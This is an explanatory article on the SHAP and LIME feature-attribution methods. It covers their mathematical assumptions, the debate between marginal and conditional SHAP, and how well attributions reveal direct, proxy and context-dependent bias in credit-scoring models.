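# What SHAP and similar explanation methods assume, and the context-dependent bias they can miss

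## How SHAP and LIME score inputs, and what makes a bias depend on context

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. A bank, for example, might train a model on its past loans to score new applicants, and the model may combine income, debts, job history and other inputs in ways too complex for anyone to read directly. SHAP and LIME run the model on altered versions of a case, record how the output changes, and give each input a number, called an attribution, for its part in the original output. Researchers call an explanation made after training, without changing the model, a post-hoc explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, that of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input.

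SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods of their kind. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared ten explanation tools by the number of stars users had given them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and these two had the most. Stars measure popularity among programmers and are weak evidence of accuracy.

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a family of measures of how strongly each input influences a system's output. One intended use was explaining a specific credit decision. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that the complexity of some models raises the risk that biases go undetected. They also summarise guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors, under which insurers could make the use of a complex system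 conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Under the same guidance, insurers should recognise the limits of these tools and consider a simpler model where the stakes are high.

Attributions can help an auditor work out where to start looking for the source of a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model predicts a higher risk of default for women than for men. SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output, so the differences between women's and men's average attributions for each input add up to the whole gap. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, uses this property to divide such a gap among the inputs. It simulates a lender with four inputs (job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments), makes the true risk of default independent of sex, and then lowers women's reported incomes. The trained model rates women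 as riskier, and the division assigns the excess to reported income.

### The Shapley value

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods that compute or estimate a quantity from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, in which the inputs take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. The Shapley value of input i is

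$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all inputs and n is their number. S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S. Lundberg and Lee define it as v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where f is the model, X is a randomly drawn case and x_S is the applicant's values for the inputs in S.

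The square bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when we learn input i in addition to the inputs in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i when all the inputs arrive one at a time in random order. The sum is the average change that input i produces over all possible orders.

Suppose a model computes a credit score from two inputs, the applicant's group g and work pattern c, each coded −1 or +1. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The score is 50 + 5g + 5c, and the applicant has g = c = +1.

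With nothing known, g and c both average zero, so v(none) = 50. Knowing only the group gives v(g) = 55, knowing only the work pattern gives v(c) = 55, and knowing both gives v(both) = 60. If the group comes first, it raises the expected score from 50 to 55, and the work pattern then raises it to 60. In the reverse order, the work pattern adds the first 5 points and the group adds the next 5. Each input adds 5 in either order, so its attribution is 5. The two attributions account for the 10 points between the average score of 50 and this applicant's 60.

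Lundberg and Lee justify dividing the output this way with a uniqueness theorem. It covers explanations that consist of a base value plus one term for each input present, a form shared by LIME and five other methods in use at the time. Among these explanations, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The base value and the attributions must sum to the model's actual output. An absent input must receive zero. If a revised model gives an input at least as large a contribution as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's attribution must not fall. The theorem is a limited justification because it applies only once somebody has chosen v. Sarpong and Commey stress that it leaves this choice open, and they regard the choice as often the most consequential in the whole procedure.

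Calculating exact SHAP values takes much more computation as inputs are added, because it requires v for every possible set of inputs. There are 4 sets for the two-input score, 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty, which Sarpong and Commey give as roughly the practical limit. Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and estimates the values by regression. TreeSHAP, a later variant, uses the structure of models built from decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

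### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a different method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a year before SHAP. LIME replaces a complicated model with a simple one that a person can read, but only for inputs near the case being explained.

LIME first describes the case in readable parts, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes altered copies by switching off random selections of these parts, then runs the model on each copy and records the output. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K parts. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions, so a part left out of it gets no attribution, even if it had a small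 effect. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies and a limit of ten words in their tests on product reviews.

LIME gives the same answer as SHAP for the two-input credit score, provided that switching an input off means setting it to its average of zero. The original and its three altered copies score 60, 55, 55 and 50. A linear formula that starts at 50 and adds 5 for each input left on fits these scores exactly, whatever the copies' weights. The two methods agree here because the model is linear. For other models, the result depends on the weights. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. It gives more weight to copies with nearly all of the parts or nearly none, and it differs from the weighting that Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

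In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

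This was a clear success, but the case was favourable because snow pushed the prediction towards "wolf" in every picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. One number per patch is enough to convey such a consistent effect. The experiment does not show how well students would have done with a cue that counted for "wolf" in some pictures and against it in others.

### What the attributions assume

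Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They propose a ten-item checklist of choices that anyone publishing attributions should report, several of which are directly relevant to an audit for discrimination.

SHAP and LIME cannot simply leave an input out, because a model that expects an income must receive one. They have to substitute another value, and someone has to choose it. SHAP draws its substitutes from a set of cases called the background data, or baseline, which in the credit example was the whole population. If the auditor instead compares the applicant with a single reference person who has g = c = −1, then v(none) = 40, v(g) = v(c) = 50 and v(both) = 60, and each input receives 10. If the background data come only from the applicant's own group, then v(none) and v(g) are both 55, v(c) and v(both) are both 60,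 and the group receives 0. The attribution for group is therefore 5, 10 or 0 for the same model and applicant, depending on the background data. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, but an auditor who compares women only with other women will find that sex contributed nothing.

In the credit example, group and work pattern were independent, but real inputs seldom are. Age is correlated with years in work, and income with postcode. Lundberg and Lee define v as the expected output given the known inputs, which accounts for these correlations, but they offer independence as an optional simplification for the calculation. Salih and colleagues observe that SHAP as commonly run, like LIME, treats the inputs as independent. Filling in an applicant's age while ignoring the employment record can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of service, and the model's output for such impossible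 applicants affects the attribution. Researchers disagree over whether to fill in missing inputs without regard to the known ones (marginal SHAP) or with values likely given the known ones (conditional SHAP).

Impossible applicants also make it possible to disguise an unfair model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sketch a proof that a fair model and an unfair one can receive identical explanations from any method that only feeds in cases and reads the outputs. The unfair model is built to behave well on the artificial cases an explanation method generates and badly on real applicants. The paper concludes that post-hoc explanation can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Someone has to build such a model deliberately, so the proof is poor evidence about what an ordinary lender's model does, but it does show that an explanation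 with no sign of bias doesn't guarantee a fair model.

Both methods also assume that joint effects can be divided among single inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the difficulty with a model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs equal 1 at the point being explained and 0 at the baseline. Changing either input alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. The Shapley value gives each input one half. These scores correctly add up to the change in output, but a reader cannot use them to tell this model from one in which each input adds one half by itself. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the inputs' separate effects. Some methods score interactions separately, but the standard output of SHAP or LIME includes them in the scores for single inputs.

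LIME adds an assumption about what counts as nearby. Suppose a lending model ignores income above £40,000 but lowers applicants' scores steeply below it, and an applicant earns £45,000. Income appears irrelevant if the altered copies that carry weight stay within a few thousand pounds of the original, because the fitted line is flat, but it appears important if they range more widely. The explanation therefore depends on the width σ, and nothing in the model determines what σ should be. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest telling users how well the line fits.

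The scores also depend on the list of inputs, which someone fixes before any calculation starts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. An explanation that scores patches of the picture cannot express what this model does, because no patch is responsible for the label. In lending, if the model does not take sex as an input, sex receives no attribution, however the model's decisions affect women. If occupation enters as forty separate yes-or-no columns, its influence may be split into forty small scores, and an auditor who reads only the highest scores could overlook it.

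Attributions for single cases are often averaged to rank inputs for the model as a whole. In the two-input score, half of all applicants have an attribution of +5 for group and half have −5, so the plain average is zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 5, which shows that group matters but not whom it favours. Ribeiro and colleagues, who add up the absolute values of LIME's weights to select representative cases, warn that inputs important to a model overall may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa.

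A ranking also describes only one model. Salih and colleagues trained four types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten inputs for 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in one, seventh in another and last in the other two. Some of this variation is probably noise, since five inputs in one model had attributions close to zero and their order means little. Still, anyone who read the ranking as a fact about heart attacks would have reached a different conclusion with each model.

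### Direct, proxy and context-dependent bias

An auditor looks for differences in how a model treats groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. These differences can arise in several ways, and attributions represent some of them better than others.

Direct bias is a difference in output caused by the model's use of the protected attribute itself. The score 50 + 5g + 5c, where g stands for sex, is directly biased because changing g from +1 to −1 while keeping the work pattern fixed lowers the score by 10 points for every applicant. A counterfactual test reruns the model with the protected attribute changed and compares the outputs. It gives a difference of 10 here, whereas SHAP gave an attribution of 5. The two figures are consistent, because SHAP compared the applicant with the population average, which lies halfway between the groups, and the test compared the applicant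 with someone from the other group. But a reader who takes the attribution of 5 as the effect of belonging to the other group will underestimate that effect by half. Sarpong and Commey find a similar error in published applied work, where writers treat an attribution as the amount by which the output would change if the input rose by one unit.

Proxy bias is a difference between groups that arises through another input correlated with the protected attribute. Popoola and Sheppard mention postcode as a stand-in for race and occupation as a stand-in for gender. Suppose the lender removes g from its model and scores applicants by 50 + 5c, but work pattern is now correlated with sex, so that c is +1 for four in five members of one group and one in five of the other. The first group now averages 53 points and the second 47. SHAP will attribute the whole difference to work pattern. This describes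 the model accurately, but an auditor will notice the bias only if they already know how work patterns differ between the groups.

Context-dependent bias is bias whose presence, size or direction changes with other inputs, the subgroup or the surrounding text. For example, a lender's model might deduct ten points for irregular working hours if the applicant is a woman and nothing if the applicant is a man. Sex would then affect the score only for applicants with irregular hours. Popoola and Sheppard describe a hypothetical pair of loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Comparing approvals would not reveal that the two applicants face different criteria.

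A direct or proxy bias can also be context-dependent. "Direct" and "proxy" describe how a difference arises, while "context-dependent" means that it varies between applicants. The context-dependent deduction for irregular hours is also direct, because the model uses sex to apply it. A postcode that counts against applicants only when their income is low could produce a context-dependent proxy bias.

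### Group averages and individual results

"Bias" can refer to two different measurements. The first is the gap between the average results of two groups, which demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires to be zero. The second is the change in one person's result when the protected attribute changes and everything else stays the same. The lending examples show how much the two can differ.

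| Model | Gap between group averages | Change in one applicant's score when group changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 5g + 5c, work pattern independent of group | 10 | 10 |
| 50 + 5g + 5c, work pattern correlated with group | 16 | 10 |
| 50 + 5c, work pattern correlated with group | 6 | 0 |
| Ten points off for women with irregular hours | 1 | 10 with irregular hours, otherwise 0 |

The correlated cases use the four-in-five and one-in-five shares given above. The bottom row assumes that one woman in ten works irregular hours and that men and women otherwise score alike. A reader could easily dismiss that row's average gap of one point as noise, but each woman who works irregular hours loses ten points.

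Gaps can also cancel, as in SHAP's lending tutorial, which simulates two reporting errors at once. One shortens women's job histories, which makes women look riskier, and the other omits some of their defaults, which makes them look safer. Together, the errors leave women's average predicted risk not measurably different from men's. Dividing the gap by input does recover both effects, which counts in the method's favour. But the model picks up the favourable error through a score for purchases of a certain brand, an input correlated with sex, so women who do not buy that brand are harmed by the shortened job history without the offsetting benefit.

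SHAP could separate the two effects because they acted through different inputs. If a single input had raised the scores of some women and lowered those of others by the same amount, its average attribution for women would have been close to zero, and SHAP's breakdown by input would have shown little or nothing.

### Errors in the labels

A model learns from labels, such as a lender's records of who defaulted, and those labels may be unfair. An explanation of the model cannot by itself show whether the labels are fair.

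In another simulation, SHAP's tutorial sets women's recorded default rate at 30 per cent and men's at 40, although their true risk is equal. Neither the model's outputs nor the attributions show a significant gap between women and men, because none of the four inputs is correlated with sex and so the model cannot reproduce the error in the records. When the tutorial adds the brand-purchase score, a gap appears and SHAP attributes it to that score. The lender measures purchases correctly, but the score allows the model to reproduce the error in the default records.

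The tutorial's partial remedy is to add sex to the inputs and retrain the model. The part of the gap that came from the faulty records then moves from brand purchases to sex, but the part that came from misreported job histories does not move. This works in the simulation because its designer made true default risk independent of sex. A real auditor would have to establish that from other evidence.

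The same problem affects the example of women's under-reported income. SHAP correctly assigned the gap to reported income, but it would also have done so if women in that population really had earned less. The lender should repair its data if the income was under-reported, but if women did earn less, it must decide how to treat a real difference in risk between two protected groups. As the tutorial acknowledges, the attributions look the same either way, and an auditor can tell the cases apart only by finding out what the women actually earned.

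## Whether scores should describe the model alone or the data as well

Researchers disagree over whether SHAP should give a score to an input that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. For example, a lender's model might ignore applicants' ethnic group but use their postcodes, even though the groups tend to live in different places. Some researchers want scores to describe only how the output responds to the inputs, while others want them to also reflect which inputs occur together in the population. They disagree about what should stand in for the missing inputs when calculating the value function v(S), the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

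### The two value functions

Let x_S be the applicant's values for the known inputs, and let X_S̄ be the missing inputs, which vary from person to person. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Marginal SHAP draws the missing values from everyone in the background data, whatever the known values are. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share the known values. Many papers call marginal SHAP interventional and conditional SHAP observational. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two value functions agree only when the inputs are independent, as they were in the two-input credit score above.

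Suppose a model scores applicants by 50 + 10z, where z is the postcode, coded −1 or +1. The model also receives the applicant's group g, coded the same way, but doesn't use it. For each variable, the two values are equally common, and z equals g for 90 per cent of people. An applicant with z = g = +1 scores 60, 10 points above the average of 50.

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
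| None | 50 | 50 |
| Postcode only | 60 | 60 |
| Group only | 50 | 58 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

The two columns differ only where the group is known but the postcode is not. Marginal SHAP still averages over all postcodes, which gives 50. Conditional SHAP averages over members of the applicant's group. Nine in ten of them score 60 and one in ten scores 40, which gives 58.

Each feature's attribution is the average of what it adds in the two orders. In the marginal version, the postcode adds 10 points in either order and the group adds nothing, so their attributions are 10 and 0. In the conditional version, the group adds 8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 4. The postcode adds 10 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its attribution is 6.

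The average scores of the two groups are 58 and 42, a gap of 16 points. Marginal SHAP still assigns the group 0, which correctly describes the formula, because changing g while keeping the postcode would not change anyone's score. If the lender replaces the model with 50 + 10g, which uses the group directly and ignores the postcode, then for the same applicant the group gets the attribution the postcode had, and the postcode gets 0.

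| Model | Marginal: postcode, group | Conditional: postcode, group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 10z | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 16 |
| 50 + 10g | 0, 10 | 4, 6 | 20 |

Marginal SHAP separates direct use of the group from use of a proxy, but the group's score leaves out any gap that comes through the proxy. Conditional SHAP reflects the association in both models but makes its source harder to identify. An auditor who sees a score of 4 for group cannot tell whether the model uses the group a little or not at all. The problem gets worse as the correlation between postcode and group rises. If the two always matched, conditional SHAP would give each input a score of 5 in both models.

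If the lender drops g from the list of inputs, both versions give all 10 points to the postcode and no score to g.

The proxy gap still appears in marginal SHAP's scores for postcode, which average +8 in one group and −8 in the other. An auditor who has recorded each applicant's group can compare the scores between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) builds a test on this idea. A second model predicts each person's group from their attributions, and if it does better than chance, the first model fails the test of equal treatment. In the postcode example, the second model would be correct nine times in ten. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can also detect opposite effects within a group that cancel in an average.

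The strength of the association between postcode and group may depend on context. Suppose the lender works in two towns of equal size. Postcode matches group for 90 per cent of people in the first town and for 50 per cent, no better than chance, in the second. The model 50 + 10z produces a gap of 16 points between the groups in the first town and none in the second. For an applicant with z = g = +1, marginal SHAP gives 10 points to postcode and 0 to group in both towns. If the auditor analyses the towns separately, conditional SHAP gives 6 to postcode and 4 to group in the first town, and 10 and 0 in the second. If the auditor pools the towns, it gives 8 and 2 in both, which is wrong for each.

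### The case for marginal SHAP

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version of SHAP is right and the conditional version is a mistake. Its example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. Each input is 0 or 1, and the two always match. When both are 1, the output is half a point above its average. Conditional SHAP gives a quarter of a point to each input, even though the second has no effect on the output.

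Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that someone belongs to group +1, their postcode is more likely to be +1, but typing +1 into the group field of the lender's software doesn't change the postcode field. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's real attributes, which may cause one another in ways nobody has worked out, from the numbers entered into the model, which cause the output but don't affect one another.

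The marginal value function measures the effect of setting some of the entries. It holds them fixed and lets the rest vary as they do in the population, including any correlations among the rest. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, it is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks a value that someone has set. The only causal knowledge required is that a model's inputs determine its output, which is true of any model.

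Lundberg and Lee offered the marginal version of SHAP as a simplification. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the correct quantity, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, traces where the extra score in conditional SHAP comes from. If the group comes first in the postcode example, it receives 8 points and the postcode 2, as though belonging to a group determined where people live. If the postcode comes first, it receives all 10, as though where people live determined their group. Conditional SHAP averages the two. Rozenfeld shows that for two inputs this is the average of the attributions under two opposite causal stories, and concludes that the method mistakes correlation for causation in both directions at once. (Causal versions of SHAP, by contrast, ask the user to say which way the influence runs.)

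For a linear model with weights β₁ and β₂, and two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, Rozenfeld gives the conditional attribution of the first input as

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

The first term is the marginal attribution, and the second is what the correlation adds. In the postcode example, where ρ is 0.8, the formula gives the same 6 and 4. An input the model ignores still receives a score because, when β₁ = 0, the first term disappears but ½ρβ₂x₁ remains.

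Rozenfeld's criticism is a good one against anyone who reads the group's 4 points as an effect of group membership on the score. It is weaker against a reader who takes the 4 points as information about the score, since knowing an applicant's group improves a guess at their score even though the model ignores group membership.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically on linear models, taking the correct attribution to be an input's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal SHAP came closer to this on simulated data and on sensor readings from smartphones. But this is the same quantity that marginal SHAP computes for a linear model, so the result was almost guaranteed.

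### The case for conditional SHAP

By contrast, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition as the target and treat Kernel SHAP's independence assumption as a source of error. In one simulation, they fitted a linear model to three inputs and raised the correlation among them in steps from 0 to 0.98. Kernel SHAP did well when the inputs were independent, but all of the conditional methods they tried beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against exact conditional Shapley values, so their result depends on the definition they started from, just as Janzing and colleagues' result depends on theirs, and neither experiment can establish what an attribution ought to mean.

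A better argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP runs the model on applicants who could not exist. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version, gives the example of licensed drivers under 16. The training data contained no such people, so nothing has constrained the model's output for them.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that this can make an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99 per cent of the cases, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that identified these outliers perfectly. An outlier differs from other cases because its first five inputs disagree with the other fifteen, so those five should receive the highest scores. Marginal SHAP failed to rank them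 highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. It failed because it mixes values from different cases, which creates new outliers that the model also flags. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

This is stronger evidence than the comparisons on linear models because the correct answer does not come from either definition of SHAP. However, the task suits the conditional version, since the model's only purpose was to detect broken correlations. A lender's model that adds up a few inputs would behave much more predictably on odd combinations. Rozenfeld considers the problem practical, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and expects that researchers can at least partly fix it. That is reasonable in theory, but an auditor has to work with the model as it is.

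Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal SHAP can hide a model's dependence on a protected attribute. If the other inputs reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model's formula with an estimate from those inputs. The new model gives the same outputs for real people, but sex no longer appears in its formula, so the marginal attribution for sex drops to zero. Conditional SHAP runs the model only on realistic cases, so any two models that agree on all those cases get the same explanation.

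They tested this on the Census Income data, a standard dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when sex was switched. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. Marginal SHAP gave sex an overall score of zero in the second network. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

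The zero is correct about direct bias, though Frye and colleagues present it as a failure. The penalty trained the network to give the same prediction when sex is switched, and a counterfactual test would confirm that it largely does. Almost nobody's prediction has changed, so the zero misleads only an auditor who takes it to mean that women's predictions have improved. Much as in the move from 50 + 10g to 50 + 10z in the postcode example, marginal SHAP shows a complete change of mechanism, while conditional SHAP shows that the results are much the same.

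In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains matched the conditional scores of the original model. So when a model is accurate, conditional SHAP describes how well each input predicts the outcome in the data. From a high conditional score for ethnic group in an accurate credit model, an auditor could learn that group membership helps to predict default in the lender's records, but not whether or how the model uses it.

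### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional SHAP requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, for every set of known inputs. An auditor can find these distributions by counting when there are only two yes-or-no inputs. But with twenty inputs, hardly anyone in the data will share an applicant's exact values for more than a few of them, so the auditor has to estimate the distributions for larger sets.

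Aas and colleagues propose four ways of doing so. The first assumes that the inputs jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. The second keeps each input's own distribution and assumes the normal form only for the dependence between them. The third assumes no particular shape and gives most weight to the people who most resemble the applicant on the known inputs. The third method worked very well with a few known inputs but performed worse than the normal methods when there were more, so the fourth uses that method for sets of up to three known inputs and a normal method for larger sets.

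The weighting method also requires the user to choose a width, much as LIME does. A narrow width relies on a few close matches, which makes the estimates noisy. A very wide one gives everybody nearly the same weight, so the result approaches marginal SHAP.

Frye and colleagues instead train one neural network to fill in missing inputs with plausible values and another to predict the model's output directly from whichever inputs are known. On the census data, the mean squared error in predicting the model's output from partial information was 0.034 with marginal filling-in, 0.030 with the first network and 0.025 with the second. Even perfect estimates would leave some error, because partial information does not fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues could calculate this minimum error only for the drug data, where it was 0.0436 and the second network's error was 0.0441.

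These are improvements, but they make the audit depend on a second model that may have its own errors. Users also can't easily tell how large those errors are. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two current software packages that estimate conditional importance, including the one developed from Aas and colleagues' work, supply no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

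Partly for these reasons, most users get the marginal version whether or not they have thought about it. *Semiparametric Inference* notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default. TreeSHAP also has an older mode, which follows the paths through a model's decision trees and partly accounts for correlation between features. Frye and colleagues found that the older mode's scores roughly tracked the marginal ones, so switching to it does not produce conditional SHAP.

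*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) introduces a method that separates an input's standalone effect from its interactions, and compares input rankings under marginal sampling and under sampling from similar cases. The two rankings put roughly three in four pairs of inputs in the same order on Californian house prices, and about nine in ten on insurance data. The largest changes involved strongly correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude. The comparisons covered only 20 cases per dataset and conditioned on only the two inputs most correlated with the one in question, so a full conditional analysis might differ more. The paper keeps marginal sampling as its default and recommends reporting results from both when inputs are strongly correlated.

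### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Lundberg and Lee, argues that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general, and that the choice should depend on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it scores only the inputs the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it shares the score among correlated inputs that carry the same information.

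Chen and colleagues' example of the first kind is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would change the decision. They trained a linear model of default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then set up to ten inputs to the population average, one at a time, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because conditional SHAP had given some of its score to inputs with little effect on the model, and changing those did little to lower the risk.

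For a linear model, however, the marginal attribution of an input is exactly how much the output changes when that input is set to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to do better. The exercise also assumes that applicants can change one input while the others stay fixed. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also have a shorter record with their employer, and both changes will affect the output of the lender's model.

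Their second example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to use one input from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it gave some score to genes that the model had left out in favour of a correlated gene. A biologist wants to know about those genes whether or not this particular model used them.

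The conditional version was unnecessary even here. Marginal SHAP did about as well when Chen and colleagues fitted a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

An audit for discrimination can involve both kinds of question. Marginal SHAP addresses whether the lender's model uses ethnic group, which depends on the model alone. Whether applicants from one group receive worse scores because of where they live also depends on the population, and Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP can help answer this, even when the protected attribute is not an input. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using a health survey of about 25,000 Americans. When they added body mass index to the list of inputs to be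 explained, conditional SHAP gave it a substantial score, although the model had never received it. An auditor could add ethnic group to the list in the same way, and in the postcode example would recover the scores of 6 and 4.

This relaxes the rule that an attribute outside the model receives no score, but the auditor must have data on the attribute and think to add it. Anyone with those data can also compare the groups' average scores directly. Chen and colleagues themselves note that a simple analysis of correlations would also identify such stand-ins. In the postcode example, the direct comparison gives the full gap of 16 points, which an auditor cannot work out from a score of 4.

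### Restricting marginal SHAP to realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. Two of them had written the case for marginal SHAP with Janzing. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in missing inputs as marginal SHAP does but then discards the combinations that fall outside a region Z of realistic cases:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z\bigr]$$

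The user has to define Z, for instance by training a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones or by keeping the most typical 99.9 per cent of the population. The method then no longer depends on what the model does with impossible cases, such as licensed drivers aged 12. It can also withstand the deception that Popoola and Sheppard describe, in which a developer hides a bias by making the model behave well only on artificial cases.

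Discarding combinations brings back some of the correlation that marginal SHAP was meant to ignore. In the postcode example, if Z includes all four combinations of postcode and group, the result is plain marginal SHAP, with scores of 10 and 0. If the user instead limits Z to the most typical 90 per cent of people, only those whose postcode matches their group remain. The group then determines the postcode, and the scores become 5 and 5. The input the model ignores receives half of the total, more than conditional SHAP gave it. A narrow definition of "realistic" also excludes real people, in this case one applicant in ten.

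Taufiq and colleagues measured the trade-off with a model that had two correlated inputs (correlation 0.85) but used only the first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused second input as more important in 4 per cent of cases, conditional SHAP in more than 30 per cent and marginal SHAP in none. They then changed the model's behaviour only on unrealistic combinations of the two inputs. After this change, marginal SHAP ranked the second input as more important in more than half of cases, and ManifoldShap in about 10 per cent.

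The experimenters also built a deliberately biased classifier for COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The classifier used only race for realistic cases, and two invented inputs correlated with race for unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional SHAP both ranked an invented input as the most important more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented input first. The conditions favoured ManifoldShap, because the experimenters used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic cases to build the deception and to detect it, whereas a real auditor would have to guess the developer's boundary.

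### Retraining a model with correlated inputs

All of these versions explain a single trained model, and when inputs are highly correlated, training may produce quite different models from the same data. The two postcode models, 50 + 10z and 50 + 10g, give the same score to nine applicants in ten. The random numbers used in training could determine which one a lender gets. Marginal SHAP would rank the postcode first in one model and the group first in the other, and conditional SHAP would do the same by a narrower margin.

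In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this. If two inputs are strongly correlated and similarly important, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they examined. They conclude that, for such inputs, an audit that looks for a proxy by its SHAP rank is no more reliable than a coin flip.

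The randomness arises in training. Once the lender has a trained model, that model either uses ethnic group or doesn't, and an auditor can establish which, even if a retrained model might have turned out differently. The theorem is a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a finding about the lender's data or its methods in general. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This describes the training process well but may not describe the model used to decide on applications.

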